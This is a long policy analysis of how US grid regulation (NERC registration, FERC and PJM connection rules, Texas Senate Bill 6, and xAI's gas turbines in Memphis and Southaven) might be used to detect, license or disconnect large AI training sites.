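Grid engineers want a data center's power draw to be steady, but an inspector with a meter at the grid connection relies on the swings that training causes. Limits on those swings would therefore make training harder to detect. Southern Company already has such a limit, and PJM plans to develop limits on how fast a large site may change its draw. NERC's first standards set no limit on swings, but its later ones could well do so. Ride-through rules shouldn't affect detection much, because they concern what a site does during a disturbance on the grid.

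If keeping the grid stable conflicts with detecting AI training, grid stability will almost certainly take priority. Utilities have a legal duty to keep the system stable, and a failure could cut off power to hospitals and homes that have nothing to do with AI. No US agency currently has a duty to detect training. If the rules required sites to smooth their power draw, inspectors could not treat a steady draw as grounds for suspicion, because a site with no visible training cycle would be complying with the rules.

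NERC's recorders would not solve this problem, because they measure power after any smoothing inside the site. Reliability law gives NERC little reason to demand readings from inside a data center that draws power smoothly from the grid, so an AI regulator would need another legal basis for them. Requiring those readings in an AI statute or license from the start would be easier than adding the requirement after the industry had built its sites around grid standards.

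### Could the reliability register become an AI register?

The main obstacle is the law's purpose. Section 215 allows standards that protect the reliable operation of the Bulk-Power System. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) describes this system as the facilities and control systems needed to run an interconnected transmission network, plus the generation needed to keep it reliable. An AI model that helped someone build a weapon would not normally disturb any of these.

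NERC could probably justify asking whether a site trains AI models, because training and inference affect the grid differently. It would have more trouble justifying questions about how many FLOP a run used or what the finished model can do. A grid operator that ordered a site to shut down because its run had passed 10^26 FLOP would exceed its authority, and the owner could challenge the order in court.

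An AI regulator could still use some of the information. NERC publishes the names of registered companies and the functions they perform, so anyone could look up which companies own or operate large computing sites. The detailed models and connection data would be confidential, but the law that restricts EIA's survey doesn't apply to them, and Congress could authorize FERC to share them with an AI regulator. As with the survey, sharing might make companies less candid, and NERC depends heavily on companies to report their own violations.

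Congress could avoid most of this by using registration only to trigger reporting duties under a separate AI statute. The statute could require every company registered as the owner or operator of a computing site to tell the AI regulator what chips it has, who uses them and how much training they do. NERC's purpose would not change, and the regulator would get a list of large sites that NERC had already compiled and had its own reasons to keep current. But the regulator would need another way to find smaller sites, and it would not control the size threshold for registration. NERC raised that threshold from 20 MW to 50 MW in four months for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and it could raise it again.

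## The fight over connecting data centers to the US grid

NERC's rules mainly concern sites that already draw power from the grid. Utilities and grid operators deal with a data center years earlier, when its developer applies for a connection. A developer whose chips have no electricity would accept many conditions to get it, so connection looks like a good time to impose AI oversight. Since October 2025, federal officials, states and power companies have been fighting over who sets the terms of connection, and FERC's decisions so far are the best evidence on whether an AI oversight condition would be legal.

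### How a large customer gets power

A data center developer asks the local utility for a number of megawatts at a particular place and date. Engineers at the utility, the grid operator or both simulate the grid with the new load added, including at peak demand and with important lines out of service. If equipment would overload, they work out what the utility has to build. The developer then signs contracts, the utility builds any upgrades needed, and power often arrives in stages as the site grows.

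These studies cover the load's electrical effects, not what the customer does with the power. Utilities generally must serve anyone in their territory who pays the approved price. Local governments decide on land use. FERC regulates transmission service, but the utility usually buys that service on the data center's behalf. The data center itself is normally a retail customer, and states regulate retail service.

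The studies can take about nine months, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, and construction adds more time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, long enough for 18 consecutive 90-day training runs.

A customer normally pays for equipment that serves only its own site. Upgrades to the shared network are more contentious, because the transmission owner can recover their cost from all its transmission customers. If the data center opens late or never opens, other customers may pay for upgrades that nobody needed.

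A new line to the site also doesn't help without enough power plants to supply it. PJM, whose region has 67 million people, uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Its summer 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement even though the price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day (POWER Magazine, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*). According to an investment newsletter, only 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought was new (Gayed 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*).

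### Data centers at power plants

Some developers tried to avoid the wait by building next to an existing plant and taking power directly from it. In 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve such an arrangement at a nuclear plant. The utilities Exelon and AEP objected that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying for it, and that replacing the plant's capacity would take years. FERC rejected the plan, according to Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan*. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants and wants to sell their output to data centers, then filed a complaint against PJM.

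FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued on December 18, found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they did not set out clearly enough how power plants could serve data centers on their own sites. FERC told PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. One lets a site connect before the network upgrades are finished if it accepts interruptions in the meantime. Others let a site reserve less power from the grid than it uses in total, with the plant supplying the rest. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing plant can't withdraw capacity from the grid until the necessary upgrades are in service, and its owner has to pay for them.

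A data center can get power sooner by agreeing to limits on its electricity use. This is the closest thing in energy law to licensing by connection, although the limits are meant to protect the grid and a customer can avoid them by waiting for ordinary service.

### The Energy Department's request and FERC's answer

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting large customers nationwide, using a law that lets his department propose rules to the commission. According to White & Case, the proposal would give FERC authority over loads of 20 MW or more that connect directly to the interstate transmission system, make customers pay the full cost of network upgrades, and have engineers study new loads and new power plants together. State regulators opposed the expansion of federal authority. *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*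 (Camacho, 2026) reports that FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and told the department in April that it would miss the April 30 deadline.

PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when it could serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*, FERC found that PJM must identify capacity shortages but need not solve them. FERC called the complaint "procedurally inadequate" but the issues very important, so a better-argued complaint might succeed. For now, PJM has no clear authority to turn away a data center, even when PJM lacks the power plants to supply it.

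FERC responded to the Energy Department on June 18 with six orders, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, instead of a national rule. It directed each operator and its utilities to justify their existing terms or propose new ones. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (FERC, 2026), the order for PJM, defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kilovolts.

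FERC wants studies of new loads to take no more than 60 to 90 days. It also wants customers to make a minimum payment toward network upgrades, backed by collateral, so that others don't pay for a data center that never opens. Sites would have to provide real-time data on their power use and pay for synchrophasors and equipment that lets someone else disconnect them remotely. An AI inspector would ask for similar things, but these requirements are all meant to keep the grid reliable or prices fair.

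The orders did not claim new authority over connecting customers. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would go further if the grid operators and states did not act.

### Why FERC rejected most of PJM's plan

PJM proposed its own plan for the shortage on August 13. The plan would have let a new large load entering service after June 1, 2027 connect without bringing new power plants, but PJM could have cut the load's power use when reserves ran low, before calling on the customers who are normally paid to reduce demand in an emergency. A data center that needed 300 MW and brought 200 MW of qualifying new capacity would have faced cuts to roughly the remaining 100 MW. PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for the uncovered part in its auctions, starting with 2029/2030.

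On October 9, FERC rejected both the curtailment service and the rules for bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC found that some provisions appeared to be outside its jurisdiction and that PJM had not shown that others were just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. In the passage on jurisdiction, quoted by Gayed, FERC objected that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." PJM had intended to let states and utilities choose the individual customers, but this evidently did not satisfy the commission.

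FERC accepted the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads, and PJM may file a new plan, so some rules of this type may still be legal. But the order suggests that a grid operator will struggle to impose special duties on data centers, even when its reasons are clearly about electricity.

On November 16, grid operators filed their responses to the June orders. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed a single one-year review covering both new loads and new power plants. That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC wants for a load study, but it would consider supply and demand together. Other operators focused on flexible loads, customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs.

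### What each side wants

Technology companies mostly want to connect quickly and can afford to pay for it. They would probably accept collateral requirements more readily than a rule that cut their power first.

Utilities earn a return on the lines and substations they build for data centers, so they also want data centers to be connected. They are less keen on arrangements that let a data center avoid transmission charges, as Exelon and AEP showed in 2024. They also worry about paying for power plants to serve customers who may not arrive. PJM has planned a one-time auction to buy the missing 6,831 MW, but FERC suspended the plan in September for up to five months, partly over who would pay.

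Existing independent generators gained from the October decision because removing part of data-center demand from the auctions would have reduced competition for their capacity, and PJM would have given data centers credit only for new capacity. PJM bought 138,318 MW in its last auction, so each $10 change in the daily price per megawatt shifts about $500 million a year between customers and power plants. Gayed cites a simulation in which the price would have been $555 without a cap, instead of $325.

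States want to keep control over retail customers, and many also want data center investment. Consumer advocates mainly worry about bills. Advocates from five states complained that the June order to PJM did not settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). AI safety is not among FERC's areas of reform, and none of these groups would gain directly from adding it.

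### Licensing by connection

A government might allow a site to receive power only if its owner accepted AI oversight. The terms could include a list of the site's chips, an inspector's meter behind any power-smoothing equipment, and an agreement to stop a training run on request. By Epoch AI's figures, the building and AI servers for a 300 MW site cost about $7 billion, so the owner would have a strong reason to agree rather than let the equipment sit idle. Much of the hardware for this oversight would already be in place if grid operators required the synchrophasors and remote switches on FERC's list.

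FERC or a grid operator almost certainly couldn't impose such terms under existing law. The jurisdictional objection to PJM's plan would be even stronger here, because the duties would again fall directly on retail customers and would have no connection to wholesale power. A state can regulate its own retail customers, and its legislature could tell utilities to serve only data centers that comply with the state's AI law. But a developer could build in another state, as it might do anyway to get power sooner.

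The Federal Power Act also forbids undue discrimination between customers. Treating customers differently can be lawful if it reflects a relevant difference in the service, so a grid operator could probably require a training site with large power swings to smooth them. But a 100 MW training site with a steady draw affects the grid much like any other steady 100 MW customer, so refusing it power because of its FLOP count would be hard to defend. Offering faster connections to licensed sites wouldn't avoid the problem, since the act also bars undue preference.

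Even without those two obstacles, FERC would need a reason related to its job. In 1976, the Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* that the "public interest" in the power and gas acts did not give FERC's predecessor a general mandate to combat employment discrimination. The commission could act on discrimination only where it affected matters such as the rates companies charged. Preventing the misuse of AI is also an important goal, but it is similarly remote from supplying electricity at a fair price.

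Congress could remove all three obstacles. A statute could forbid utilities from energizing a site above a certain size unless the owner held a certificate from an AI regulator. The regulator would decide the AI questions, and the utility would only have to check for the certificate. The Constitution prevents Congress from ordering state commissions to run a federal program, but Congress could place the duty directly on utilities and site owners.

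This version of the idea seems the most workable, but it also relies least on energy regulators' existing powers. It would need new AI legislation, and the permitting bill that Congress passed in December 2026 shows that legislators are keen to build energy infrastructure faster. The statute would also have to cover existing sites. FERC's June orders are forward-looking and meant to avoid disturbing agreements already in place, and a license designed the same way would leave out every campus connected before it took effect.

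### Following a project before it opens

In an October 2026 filing to FERC, the Energy Department asked for better information about planned data centers. It said that continuously tracking whether a project opens, shrinks, is delayed or gets cancelled could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) called the filing rare.

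The registry that FERC accepted on October 9 could supply much of this. Under PJM's proposal, it would record each large load's location, opening date, peak demand, planned growth, backup generation and fuel. State regulators, utilities, the market monitor and FERC could see the entries, subject to confidentiality rules, and PJM would publish combined figures. An AI regulator would need legal permission to see the details.

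Advance notice would be very useful for AI oversight, because a regulator who learned of a campus years ahead could arrange metering before it opened. A 1,000 MW campus could perform roughly 4 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, depending on its chips. The record of backup generation would also help show how long a site might keep computing without the grid. But PJM's register, like NERC's, would leave out the type of chips and any site below 50 MW.

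Tracking is also necessary because plans are unreliable. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at Jefferies estimate PJM's one-time auction might buy as little as 630 MW instead of about 6,800 MW, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads. FERC wants applicants to disclose similar pending requests, since speculative and duplicate requests inflate apparent demand. A regulator who added up connection requests to predict the amount of AI computing would probably overestimate it for the same reason.

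### How delay spreads computing over more sites

Developers can avoid a slow queue. Some generate power on site, as xAI has done with gas turbines. Others can move to a region with a faster process. The Southwest Power Pool, for example, offers 90-day studies for large loads paired with new generation. A developer can also split a training run across several sites that each have some spare power.

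Epoch AI worked through the extreme case of a 10,000 MW training cluster spread over 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces about 2% of the electricity it could in a year because it runs mainly when demand peaks. The developer would build a data center near each plant and connect the data centers in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber.

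Every site would train a copy of the same model. Unlike the small sites in Rahman's study, they would exchange results after every batch of data. Epoch AI's hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and takes nearly five seconds to process a batch. To avoid slowing training by more than about 5%, the sites have to exchange results within a quarter of a second.

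Distance is a minor problem, since a signal crosses 4,800 kilometers of fiber in about 24 milliseconds. Sending the results takes most of the time and requires links of 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers. The cluster could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 500 times the FRONTIER threshold, in about 100 days, and splitting it up would add at most five days.

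Electricity is the weaker part of the example. Epoch AI concedes that these plants probably couldn't spare that much capacity, and PJM's failed auctions suggest that the region has little extra at peak times. But the sites could use less power at those times. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the US grid could take 76,000 MW of new data centers if they reduced their use for 22 hours a year. That is 0.25% of the year, so even a strict curtailment rule like PJM's would hardly reduce training.

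A run like this would be hard to miss, unlike the hidden 16-chip sites that Parshall studied, because all 23 sites would be far above the 50 MW line. But a limit on each site would not limit the total size of the run. A rule would have to count all the sites one developer uses together, and an inspector would want to know about the fiber between them as well as the power supply.

Smaller training runs could avoid the registers. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days needs about 260 MW of H100s, or roughly 140 MW of Nvidia's GB200 servers, so three to six linked sites just below 50 MW each would be enough. PJM's proposed definition counts some affiliated facilities within a mile of each other as a single load, so the developer would have to place the sites more than a mile apart.

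### Whether a queue works like a cap

Slow connections limit AI computing to some extent. Epoch AI quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying his company would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Nobody has to enforce this limit or prove what the chips were doing, because a developer can't run chips without power.

A grid connection queue restricts new power capacity but doesn't directly limit the size of a training run, as a compute threshold would. A company that already has a large campus can move chips from inference to training without asking for more power, or replace its chips with more efficient ones. Delays are therefore hardest on newcomers and may strengthen the leading developers, whose models are the most likely to need oversight. They also hold up factories and hospitals that need connections.

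Algorithms also improve during the wait for a grid connection. At the rate Parshall assumes, after 55 months a developer could do with one unit of computing what previously took about 150. A regulator with the right powers could respond by tightening a cap on computing, but under current law no one can slow the connection queue for AI safety reasons. The Energy Department, FERC and the grid operators are all trying to shorten it.

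Epoch AI expects power to remain a major challenge but not to slow the growth of AI training significantly. That may be too confident, since its example depends on finding 23 suitable sites, getting permits in many states and persuading plant owners to cooperate. Even so, a government that wanted to limit training would be unwise to rely on the queue for grid connections. The delay might give it a few years to write rules, but those rules would have to work after the data centers were connected.

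## Texas Senate Bill 6 and the power to disconnect large users

FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan partly because the plan would have determined which retail customers lost power. Texas had already given its own grid operator similar authority. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires new data centers to accept disconnection in a grid emergency and sets terms for connecting sites of more than 75 MW. It is probably the closest thing in US law to an off switch for AI computing, although legislators wrote it to deal with power shortages.

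### Why Texas could act alone

FERC's authority over power prices depends on interstate trade. ERCOT's grid serves most of Texas and has only a few small links to neighboring grids, so most of its electricity never leaves the state. The state's Public Utility Commission supervises the wholesale market, the retail market and ERCOT, so the legislature could write one law for all three.

Texas had two strong reasons to pass Senate Bill 6. In February 2021 a winter storm disabled many power plants, and ERCOT ordered utilities to cut as much as 20,000 MW. Millions of homes lost power, some for days, and more than 200 people died. Demand then began to climb. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites an ERCOT estimate of 130,000 to 150,000 MW of additional load by 2030, compared with a peak of 86,000 MW in 2024. One stated aim of the bill was to protect households by making large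 users share the outages. Utilities usually carry out outages by switching off neighborhood lines, which doesn't cut power to data centers connected directly to the transmission grid.

Texas has also moved faster than NERC to keep data centers connected during brief disturbances. The state commission unanimously adopted rules for this on July 9, 2026, while NERC doesn't expect to do so until 2027. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports industry objections that ERCOT cannot regulate retail customers, so Texas may face its own lawsuit over jurisdiction.

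### What the law requires

The connection rules in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* are mainly meant to expose projects that nobody will build. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that utilities complained that developers were requesting power at several sites, in and outside Texas, and waiting to see which one got approval first. A developer now has to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site, and disclose any similar request in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. It doesn't have to disclose requests in other states.

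The commission relaxed its financial requirements before adopting them. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes the commission's March 2026 proposal, which included a security deposit of $50,000 per megawatt and a separate non-refundable fee of the same size. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the final rules, adopted on September 18, dropped the non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power. For a 300 MW site, the fee would have been $15 million, or about 0.2% of what Epoch AI estimates such a site costs. A serious developer could easily have paid that, but someone holding five speculative places in the queue might not have.

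Customers must also report backup generators that can carry at least half of the site's demand and can't export power to the grid. Under the March proposal, customers would report the generators' fuel, any limit on their running hours, and how quickly they reach full output.

A new large load can share a connection with an existing power plant only after a review. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, refuse it or set conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement goes ahead.

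Most of the law applies only to new connections:

| Provision | Who it covers | Does it cover sites connected before 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Study fees, deposits and disclosure | New or expanded connections that bring a site above 75 MW | Only if they expand |
| Orders to run backup generators or cut use | The same customers, if their generators can carry half the site | Only if they expand |
| Review of sites at power plants | New loads above 75 MW at plants already registered by September 2025 | No |
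| Equipment for emergency disconnection | Loads connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 | No |
| Paid reductions in use | Loads of at least 75 MW that are not in another program | Yes |

The disconnection requirement has no 75 MW minimum, so it also covers smaller sites on the transmission grid. It exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. The gas exemption makes sense because cutting power to gas equipment can leave power plants without fuel.

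### The first contested case

In July 2026, the commission ruled on a 260 MW AI data center that the developer Crusoe planned beside a Texas wind farm. A data center that size is large enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days. It was the second data center at the wind farm, and the two together would use about 525 MW, roughly twice what the turbines can produce. Crusoe argued that shutting down the second in an emergency would be disproportionate, because the first was already required to shut down, which would return the wind farm's output to the grid.

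The commission disagreed and found, according to Construction Dive, that leaving the second site running while the first was off would undermine the goal of making the wind farm's capacity available to everyone else. The second site must be able to cut its whole load within 30 minutes, with a breaker physically disconnecting it if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable." The site can't earn money from demand-reduction programs tied to the arrangement.

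Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, said the order meant that such projects essentially needed "full backup capacity," meaning enough to run without the grid for a meaningful time. He later called this an untested assumption. If he is right, the threat of disconnection gives developers a reason to install generators that would let them keep running when disconnected, which would make the rule less useful for AI oversight.

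### An emergency, step by step

ERCOT's emergency levels depend mainly on its operating reserves, the spare capacity it can call on quickly. ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026) gives the triggers, and SB 6 adds new steps for large loads. In a shortage that developed slowly, events would run roughly as follows:

1. If ERCOT expects trouble a day ahead, it can call on large customers who have agreed to cut their use for payment. SB 6 requires at least 24 hours' notice for this service.
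2. If reserves fall below 2,000 MW and ERCOT doesn't expect them to recover within 30 minutes, it declares level 2. It asks the public to conserve, and industrial customers who are paid to provide reserves cut up to 1,000 MW. Utilities can save another 1,200 to 1,300 MW by lowering voltage slightly.
3. Once ERCOT has used all its market services, except those that respond automatically to frequency, it may tell a utility to make large customers run their backup generators or cut their load. ERCOT has to set a threshold for warning them, and the law requires only "reasonable notice."
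4. If reserves fall below 1,500 MW, or frequency drops below 59.8 cycles a second, ERCOT can declare level 3 and order outages. It assigns each utility a share of the total in megawatts, and ERCOT leaves the utility to decide how to cut it. A utility can then use the equipment that SB 6 requires to disconnect new data centers. It has to coordinate with the customer as far as feasible.

A large power plant can fail without warning, so an emergency might leave no time for the first steps. In September 2023, ERCOT went abruptly to a level 2 emergency alert at 7:30 in the evening, according to POWER Magazine's *ERCOT Issues First Level 2 Emergency Alert Since Winter Storm Uri*. It was ERCOT's first such alert since the 2021 storm, and it ended without forced outages.

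There is no public record of ERCOT using the SB 6 powers against a data center. Emergencies are rare and the disconnection rule covers only sites connected since the start of 2026, so the absence of a record is little evidence of whether the system would work. After an outage, the commission may review whether each utility followed its plan, under a provision in FindLaw's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding* that predates SB 6.

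### What happens to a training run

Developers regularly save the state of a training run in a file called a checkpoint, which holds the model and whatever else the software needs to resume. If the power fails without warning, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which averages about half an hour if it saves hourly. With 30 to 60 minutes' notice, it can save a checkpoint just before shutting down and lose almost nothing except the time spent offline and restarting.

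Large training runs already withstand frequent interruptions. Meta's technical report on Llama 3.1 lists 466 in 54 days, many of them caused by faulty hardware, yet more than 90% of the time still went to useful training. A four-hour outage would lengthen a 90-day run by about 0.2%. Even a repeat of the 2021 outages, which lasted nearly three days, would add about 3%.

A site with enough backup generation might not have to stop computing. The law lets it satisfy an ERCOT order at the third step by either running its generators or cutting its load, since both relieve the grid equally. SB 6 doesn't override emissions limits, so a site may be able to run diesel generators for only a limited number of hours, but most grid emergencies would probably end before then.

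### Paying customers to use less

Texas also pays large customers to reduce their use voluntarily, and cryptocurrency miners have earned a lot this way. Riot Platforms, one of the companies that sued EIA, reported earning $31.7 million in credits in August 2023. About $24 million came from selling power back at high summer prices, and about $7 million from demand-response programs. Riot mined 333 bitcoin that month, worth roughly $9 million.

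Under SB 6's paid service, by contrast, customers would compete to offer reductions, and those ERCOT called on would have to stay off until the emergency ended or they could safely return. The law excludes customers who already cut their use when wholesale prices rise or who take part in another reliability program, which would rule out Riot's 2023 strategy. In October 2025 the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) was still collecting comments on how much of the design to leave to ERCOT. Separately, ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) describes a category for loads that volunteer to cut their use early. ERCOT can count these loads differently when it divides up the outages.

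AI developers have less reason to accept such offers. At the 2025 price of about $31,000, an H100 chip that lasts four years costs about 90 cents an hour whether or not it runs. Each chip uses 1.6 kW of power, so stopping wastes about $560 of hardware time for every megawatt-hour saved, seven times the normal industrial price of the electricity. Texas wholesale prices sometimes go much higher than that, so a developer might accept offers to stop for a few hours a year, but hardly for long enough to slow its training.

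### Who shaped the law

The bill passed the Senate 31–0 and the House 103–25, and its sponsors credited long consultation. It gives power-plant owners an important protection against lower prices during shortages, when they earn the most. Wholesale prices would normally fall when customers stop using power, but SB 6 makes ERCOT adjust prices as if the curtailed demand were still there (Moore, 2025, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*). Utility Dive reported that the law would give "regulatory certainty" to generators such as Vistra and NRG and to data centers seeking to locate at power plants.

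Legislators seem to have dropped at least one proposed charge before the bill became law. The sponsors' statement describes a minimum transmission rate for customers with on-site generation, but the enacted text doesn't include one. Instead, it requires the commission to study which transmission costs customers should be unable to avoid, and to amend its rules by the end of 2026. The law also exempts a plant from the co-location review if the customer's parent company already owned most of it on January 1, 2025, which looks like a concession to particular companies.

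Companies kept seeking looser terms after the law passed. In the Crusoe case, the generators' trade group Texas Competitive Power Advocates and the gas producer BKV argued that strict conditions would discourage similar projects. The commission's final order didn't address their arguments. So far, developers have had more success reducing fees and extending deadlines than weakening the power to disconnect them.

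### Could Texas switch off an AI training run?

Using SB 6 to shut down AI computing would be harder legally than technically. The same breakers would work, and ERCOT could send a shutdown order through the utility to the data center. But ERCOT can give that order only when the grid is short of power, so SB 6 would give nobody authority to stop a dangerous training run when the grid had plenty of reserves.

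Advance notice would also make an AI shutdown order easier to evade. An hour's warning protects equipment and does the grid little harm, but it would give a developer time to copy its latest checkpoint to a data center in another state and continue training there. An effective order would have to apply to all the developer's sites at once, without warning, and cover their backup generators. It would probably also stop inference at those sites, cutting off customers who had nothing to do with the training run.

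ERCOT wouldn't know which site to disconnect, either. SB 6 gives it information about a site's demand and generators, but not about its chips or the models it trains, and the law keeps customer-specific information confidential. But Texas already has a rule, described in POWER Magazine's *Texas Mandates Cryptomining Registration, Power Demand Reporting, to Bolster Grid Reliability*, that requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register their location, owner and electricity demand if at least 10% of their load is interruptible. The rule defines a mine by the computation it performs, and legislators could define an AI training site in the same way.

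Political support for an AI shutdown would be harder to win. Disconnecting a 260 MW site during a shortage frees enough power for about 200,000 average homes, so voters can see the benefit. An AI shutdown would offer no such benefit and might last for months. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the site's power suppliers would lose about $500,000 in sales each day it stayed off, and the price protection in SB 6 wouldn't apply.

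Texas has recently used a blunter power, withholding new grid connections. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that on August 4, 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data-center connection request and threatened to deny access to projects that did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. He also paused new connections while the state examined a queue of 474,000 MW, more than five times ERCOT's 2024 peak. Less than a week later, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported that a growing group of operators, including the Bitcoin miner Mara, had agreed to the governor's standards.

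ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). ERCOT and the commission have also asked legislators for more authority over data centers (Weber 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*). The next regular session begins in January 2027. Adding chips and planned training runs to the required disclosures would be a small change to the written rules, but it would do little about campuses that already have power.

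## xAI's on-site gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

An order from ERCOT can take a data center off the grid, but it has little effect on one that runs its own power plant. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has relied heavily on gas turbines for its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2026 it had 69 turbines at one site, none with an air permit. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI.

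### The first data center in Memphis

xAI opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. The city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power corporation whose board must approve very large new customers. The board approved 150 MW for xAI in November 2024, and xAI agreed to cut its use when the grid was short. The substation needed to deliver the power opened in May 2025.

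Gas turbines on trailers supplied the rest of the power. Shelby County's health department, which issues air permits in Memphis, at first treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit. In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines permanently. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines, totaling about 420 MW, in aerial photographs. The mayor said only 15 were on, but thermal images showed heat coming from 33. In July the county approved 15 turbines totaling 247 MW, over the objections of residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby.

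### From 18 turbines to 69 in Southaven

Colossus 2, the second data center, is also in Memphis, but its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid couldn't supply enough electricity on the company's schedule. Building in Southaven also put the plant under Mississippi's air regulator instead of Shelby County's.

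On July 25, 2025, an xAI executive emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the plan. Four days later the department replied that the turbines were "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. It set no limit on their number. According to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026), xAI kept adding turbines without telling the department beforehand, and the department said in May 2026 that advance notice wasn't required.

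The best record of the plant's growth is the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech dated July 30. It lists the type, capacity, arrival date and retirement date of every temporary turbine. The totals below are sums of those entries.

| Date | Temporary turbines | Expected output (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18 | 364 |
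| Early January 2026 | 27 | 505 |
| April 7, 2026 | 37 | 805 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,702 |
| Early December 2026, if xAI kept to the schedule | 58 | 1,429 |

With 1,700 MW, a data center could perform roughly 7 × 10^27 to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, depending on its chips. That is about 70 to 120 times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

In March 2026, the state separately approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1,200 MW. Supply problems delayed some of those turbines, so the July order let 13 of the temporary ones stay past their 12-month limit, until the end of December. It also barred xAI from bringing in more temporary turbines. The company had removed the first 11 temporary turbines by August 31 (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*).

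### The lawsuit and the federal government's response

The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. The act requires a permit and the best available pollution controls before anyone builds a major new source of air pollution. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) estimated that the 27 turbines the group knew of could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that residents in a separate class action complained that the noise disrupted their sleep and lowered their property values.

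The main legal question is whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile. The turbines each weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about as long as two semi-trailers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. Under federal rules, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, reports in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that thermal drone footage showed unpermitted turbines running at Southaven nearly two weeks later.

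The federal government nevertheless sided with xAI. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down Colossus 2's power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official declared that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. EPA's administrator joined the motion in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*).

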